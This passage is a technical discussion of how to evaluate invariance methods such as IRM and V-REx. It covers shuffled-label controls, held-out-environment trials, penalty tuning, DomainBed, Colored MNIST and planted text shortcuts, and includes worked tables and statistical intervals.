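For a trained network, the analyst plants a feature S before training and then shuffles its values among held-out patients. If the error rises, the network uses S. If a network passes the tests while using a planted feature whose strength varies across environments, its invariance is spurious, and the method could also have kept natural features that vary as much. The analyst should try features both weaker and stronger than the real signal, since IRMv1 can discard a strong colour signal and keep a weak one. Planting a feature with the same strength in every environment is also useful. An invariance method should keep this feature, so if the method discards it, its success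 in discarding the others may come from suppressing useful features in general.

One negative control is to shuffle the environment labels among all the patients and repeat the whole analysis. Every relation is then the same in every group. In 200 repetitions, a 5% test should reject about 10 times, and anything from 4 to 16 is compatible with chance. ICP should nearly always report nothing, and IRM should perform about as well as pooled training. If IRM still has the same advantage over pooled training after the shuffling, that advantage does not come from differences between environments and is not evidence of invariance.

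Shuffling also shows whether the real environments differ enough for the test to detect a bad model. The analyst can take a set that should fail, such as {X2}, and compare its test statistic under the real labels with the values under shuffled ones. If the real value is typical of the shuffled values, the test cannot reject even a bad model on these data, and another model's pass means little. A full shuffle also makes the inputs alike in every group, so it cannot reveal false alarms caused by differences in inputs between environments. Shuffling only among patients with similar inputs, as in Patel's test, reduces this problem. Neither kind of shuffling can expose {X1, X2}, which also passes under the real labels.

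## Trials on held-out environments

The tests so far compare environments the analyst already has. Researchers who develop invariance methods mostly use a more direct check, in which they withhold a whole environment, train on the others, and measure how well the model predicts in the withheld one.

### Which environment to withhold

In a leave-one-environment-out trial, each environment takes a turn as the test. With five hospitals, the analyst trains five models, each on four hospitals, and averages the five results. This average can hide the trial that matters most. In the running example, only environment C has the aged instrument. The table compares the causal model, which uses exposure X1 alone, with a pooled regression on X1 and the reading X2:

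| Withheld | Pooled weights on X1 and X2 | Squared error, pooled | Squared error, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |
| B | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.25 | 1 |

Pooled regression has the lower average error, 0.81 against 1. But it has the higher error in the only trial where the withheld environment contains a change that the training data lack. If future hospitals may have worse instruments than any in the data, the third row should matter most to the analyst. In any case, the analyst should report each trial separately.

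Success in one held-out environment may also not predict much about success in another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes testing this for language models by measuring whether results on different test sets are correlated after controlling for accuracy on the training task.

The withheld environment must also be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the model starts from weights that someone else trained on a large collection of images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on either photographs alone or artistic renditions alone. Its ability to generalise to other kinds of image fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks whether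 recent gains come from better methods or from better starting weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends training from scratch or starting from weights learned without labels, and using several test environments.

### How to set the penalty weight

IRM and V-REx need a penalty weight, and the analyst has to choose it without looking at the withheld environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three rules:

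1. Set aside some cases from each training environment and choose the weight with the highest accuracy on all of them together.
2. Run a second leave-one-out trial inside the training environments, choose the weight with the best average, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the weight with the highest accuracy in the withheld environment itself.

The first rule favours weak penalties, because unstable features improve accuracy in the training environments. On training environments A and C, the pooled regression has an average error of 0.71 and the causal model has an error of 1, so this rule would choose the pooled regression.

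The second rule matches the purpose of the trial but requires more computation and more environments. With five hospitals and 20 candidate weights, it requires training 81 models for each withheld hospital, or 405 in all. With only three environments, each inner model trains on a single environment, so there is no second one to compare it with when computing an invariance penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues used a simpler version in their simulations, choosing the weight on one of their three training environments.

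The third rule gives the method information it will not have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They also argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

### How uncertain an average over five hospitals is

A trial on five hospitals has five observations, however many patients each hospital has. Suppose that five hospitals with 2,000 patients each give these accuracies:

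| Hospital withheld | Pooled training | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% | −1 |
| 2 | 74% | 77% | +3 |
| 3 | 88% | 85% | −3 |
| 4 | 61% | 70% | +9 |
| 5 | 80% | 79% | −1 |
| Average | 77% | 78.4% | +1.4 |

The accuracies for pooled training have a standard deviation of 10.2 points, so their average has a standard error of 10.2/√5 = 4.6 points. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from 64% to 90%. An analyst who treats the 10,000 patients as independent draws would report 76% to 78%, which is about 16 times too narrow. The interval for one more hospital is wider, from 46% to 100%.

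Comparing the two methods within each hospital removes some of this variation, because a hard hospital is hard for both. The interval for the difference runs from −4.5 to +7.3 points, so these data don't show which method is better. Even IRM winning in all five hospitals wouldn't have settled the question, because if the methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five 6% of the time.

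These intervals are approximate because the five models share most of their training data. Both the intervals and the earlier bound for k environments rely on the hospitals resembling a random sample. Under that bound, up to 45% of hospitals could fail even after five passes out of five. Retraining with new random seeds measures only how much training varies and does not narrow the intervals.

### Colored MNIST

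Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the task with red and green digits, so that they would know the right answer in advance. The colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A rule based on colour is therefore right in 85% of training cases and 10% of test cases, while a perfect rule based on shape is right in 75% of both. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations. The greyscale model is an ordinary network given the images without colour.

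| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| Greyscale | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |

IRM closes 89% of the gap in test accuracy between pooled training and the greyscale model. Its accuracy falls 3.9 points from training to test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale model, so IRM probably still uses colour a little.

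The results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show how much tuning on the test environment can contribute. They withheld each of the three colour environments in turn and averaged the accuracies:

| Where they chose the settings | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Inner leave-one-out trial | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Withheld environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Tuning on the withheld environment instead of the training environments added 18.4 points for IRM and 6.5 for pooled training. With tuning on the training environments, IRM had no clear advantage. This is expected, because a penalty strong enough to stop the model from using colour lowers training accuracy from 87% to 71%, so tuning for training accuracy will rule it out.

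The averages also hide poor accuracy in one environment. A model with 73% accuracy in two environments and 10% in the third would average 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for its baseline methods, which did well in the two environments where colour mostly agrees with the label and badly in the reversed one. The worst result remained far below the typical one after adding another environment where colour mostly agrees with the label, but the gap became much smaller after adding one where it mostly disagrees.

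### DomainBed and later comparisons

Colored MNIST is one of seven image datasets in DomainBed, a set of trials released by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in 2020. The others include PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods, gave each method 20 random settings per trial, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

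No method beat the average accuracy of pooled training by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing settings. When settings were chosen by validation on the training environments, pooled training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. When they were tuned on the held-out environment, IRM led by 69.2% to 68.9%, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, pooled training averaged 1.8 points higher than IRM.

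The reported error bars measure variation across the three repetitions, so they are too narrow for conclusions about new environments. Pooled training on PACS averaged 85.7 ± 0.5%, with accuracies of 88.1%, 78.0%, 97.8% and 79.1% on the four withheld styles. If these styles were a random sample of styles, the 95% interval for the average would run from 71% to 100%. Pooled training beat the best earlier result on PACS by an average of 1.2 points, but the difference was +5.1 points for paintings and between −1.4 and +1.0 for the other styles.

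*Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* (2024) reports results for pooled training, V-REx and IRM. Over five of its datasets, pooled training averages 64.2%, V-REx 61.9% and IRM 61.6%. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet. Over the other four, pooled training averages 69.2%, V-REx 69.0% and IRM 68.5%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that pooled training still often had the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (January 2026) tested a new method on data with misleading features and reported gains over pooled training of 38.9 points on the waterbird photographs, 49.5 on CelebA (celebrity faces) and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. Some older methods in that comparison did worse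 than pooled training. The new method trains on unlabelled cases from the test environment, so its gains are not evidence for methods that use data only from the training environments.

### Planted shortcuts in text

The clearest recent success for IRM is in text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created misleading features in three ways:

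- *Label-generated.* The label determines a planted word. In book reviews, for example, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the". The word matches the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test.
- *Confounding.* A hidden factor influences both the label and the planted word. The word follows this factor 99% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and always contradicts it in the test.
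- *Selection.* The researchers plant nothing and choose which texts to keep. For film descriptions, the training environments contain mostly long romances and short thrillers, and the test contains only short romances and long thrillers.

They used three tasks: whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film is a thriller or a romance. The encoder that turns text into 768 features stayed fixed, and both methods trained only a linear layer on top. The table shows accuracy in the reversed test, first for pooled training and then for IRMv1:

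| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine comparisons on held-out environments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on new cases that resembled the training data.

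Grunenwald and colleagues also used the oracle rule, choosing the penalty weight by accuracy in the reversed test. For label-generated shortcuts, that choice can't explain why IRMv1 beat pooled training. On book reviews with a fifth of the training labels flipped, IRMv1 scored between 64% and 68% at all four weights they tried, while pooled training scored 11%.

The confounding results are less secure. In the search for the penalty weight, pooled training beat IRMv1 in every confounding comparison, at every weight and on all three tasks. On news topics with a fifth of the labels flipped, pooled training scored 81%, and IRMv1 scored 77% at the weight used in the main experiments. In the main results for the same task, pooled training scored 24% and IRMv1 scored 70%. The paper nevertheless states that every version of IRM did consistently better than pooled training.

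The advantage of IRMv1 also depends on noisy labels. On news data with shortcuts generated from the labels, pooled training scored 81% and IRMv1 scored 73% when no labels were flipped. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, pooled training scored 31% and IRMv1 scored 81%. Kamath and colleagues similarly found that IRMv1 lost its lead on images when the labels were cleaner.

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. One used short biographies of people from pairs of professions, one mostly male and the other mostly female. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test environment. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Across ten pairs, average test accuracy rose from 43% with pooled training to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

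The other experiment placed an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, pooled training was 57% accurate and IRMv1 with a strong penalty was 67% accurate. But on unaltered reviews the strong penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 72%. It also overcorrected for Sandler's name, which made IRMv1 about 5 points more accurate when added to a positive review. Adding Freeman's name to a negative review still made it about 15 points less accurate. The average of these two effects looks close to invariance, although neither is zero.

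### Whether the benchmarks test invariance

DomainBed and the text study seem to disagree about IRM, but their test environments differ. The text study deliberately reverses a misleading relation between training and testing. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most popular benchmarks contain no such reversal, and that better results from pooled training on them are therefore weak evidence about invariance.

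Their evidence is "accuracy on the line", the pattern across many models that higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy elsewhere. If a feature helped prediction in the training environments and hurt it elsewhere, models that used it more would be more accurate in training and less accurate elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which testing in a new environment reveals reliance on such a feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. The main condition, as Salaudeen puts it in words in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the misleading relation has to reverse in the new environment or become much weaker relative to the noise.

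The running example shows the same thing. Take a series of models that put more and more weight on the reading X2 and the rest on exposure X1. These are their squared errors:

| Weight on X2 | At home, in A | In B | In C | Instrument error of variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

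Every improvement in the training environments carries over exactly to B, even though the better models rely more on an effect of the outcome. A benchmark that tested on B would rank pooled training first and would not reveal this weakness. When the instrument is badly worn, models that do better in the training environments do no better in the held-out one, and most do worse.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. Testing the model at a second hospital would not expose this flaw if the X-rays there also show treated patients. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, and found accuracy on the line in most of them.

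The reply is that these benchmarks represent the changes that are common in practice. Many researchers take accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious relations are rare in practice. "Invariant Risk Minimization" itself gives a reason to expect this for images. People label images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label is the same everywhere, and pooled training has a good chance of succeeding. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise note that, except in Colored MNIST, their environments change the images but probably not the relation between image and label.

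In the text study, IRMv1 is less accurate than pooled training when a new environment resembles the training data and more accurate when the shortcut reverses, so the choice between them depends on how often reversals occur. Suppose that every new environment either resembles the training data or reverses the shortcut completely. Pooled training is then the better choice unless the probability of a reversal exceeds L/(L + G), where L is the accuracy IRMv1 loses in the first case and G is the accuracy it gains in the second. This threshold is 2.2/(2.2 + 58.1), or about 4%, for film genres with planted words, and 36% for news topics with selection.

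Averages over a test environment may also hide subsets of cases on which models that were more accurate in the training environments do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, searched the test environment for such subsets, and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy in the training and test environments was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

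The X-ray result doesn't mean that better models fail on three quarters of the patients, because the search can include images that every model classifies correctly without affecting which models score higher. If better models do worse on 100 images and all models are right on 900 others, the correlation over the 1,000 is still negative. Wrong labels can also produce a negative correlation, because a more accurate model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The researchers found only weak correlations on the images that models most often misclassified, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

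Other work suggests that accuracy on the line depends on the models as well as the data. Teney, Lin and colleagues found inverse relations between home and away accuracy on several real datasets, which earlier studies had almost never reported. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour was less informative in the test data than in the training data. Home and away accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The two accuracies rose together again when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. So accuracy on the line does not prove that a dataset is free of misleading features.

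Salaudeen and colleagues are right that most of these benchmarks don't test invariance. But keeping only datasets on which pooled training fails would favour invariance methods by construction, and would not show how often such failures occur. Their suggestion to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, is better, because a researcher can choose the event before seeing how any model performs.

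### What a pass or a failure says about the parameters

A model can predict well in a held-out environment even though the parameters have changed. Suppose the held-out hospital's instrument error has variance 2. The average of X1 and X2 has an error of 0.75 there, lower than the causal model's error of 1, yet the best weights have moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.67 and 0.33.

A model can also fail even when the mechanism is the same. If the noise in lung damage doubles, the causal model's error doubles too, but its slope stays at 1. A change in how common each class is can have a similar effect. Suppose a word appears in 80% of thrillers and 20% of romances. If the two genres are equally common, a description with that word is a thriller 80% of the time. If only a fifth of the films are thrillers, the figure drops to 50%, even though people write about both genres as before. Grunenwald and colleagues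 kept the classes balanced in training and test to avoid this problem.

Failures can also arise at different stages of learning. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error in new environments into parts. On Colored MNIST, most methods achieved invariance across the training environments, but this invariance did not extend to the test environment. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, enforcing invariance made the features less useful in a new hospital.

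To find out whether the parameters changed, the analyst can refit the model on the withheld environment and use a Chow or Wald test to compare the new coefficients with the original ones. In C, refitting changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, which points to the instrument as the cause. Because the refit uses outcomes from the withheld environment, the analyst needs another, unused environment to test any revised model.
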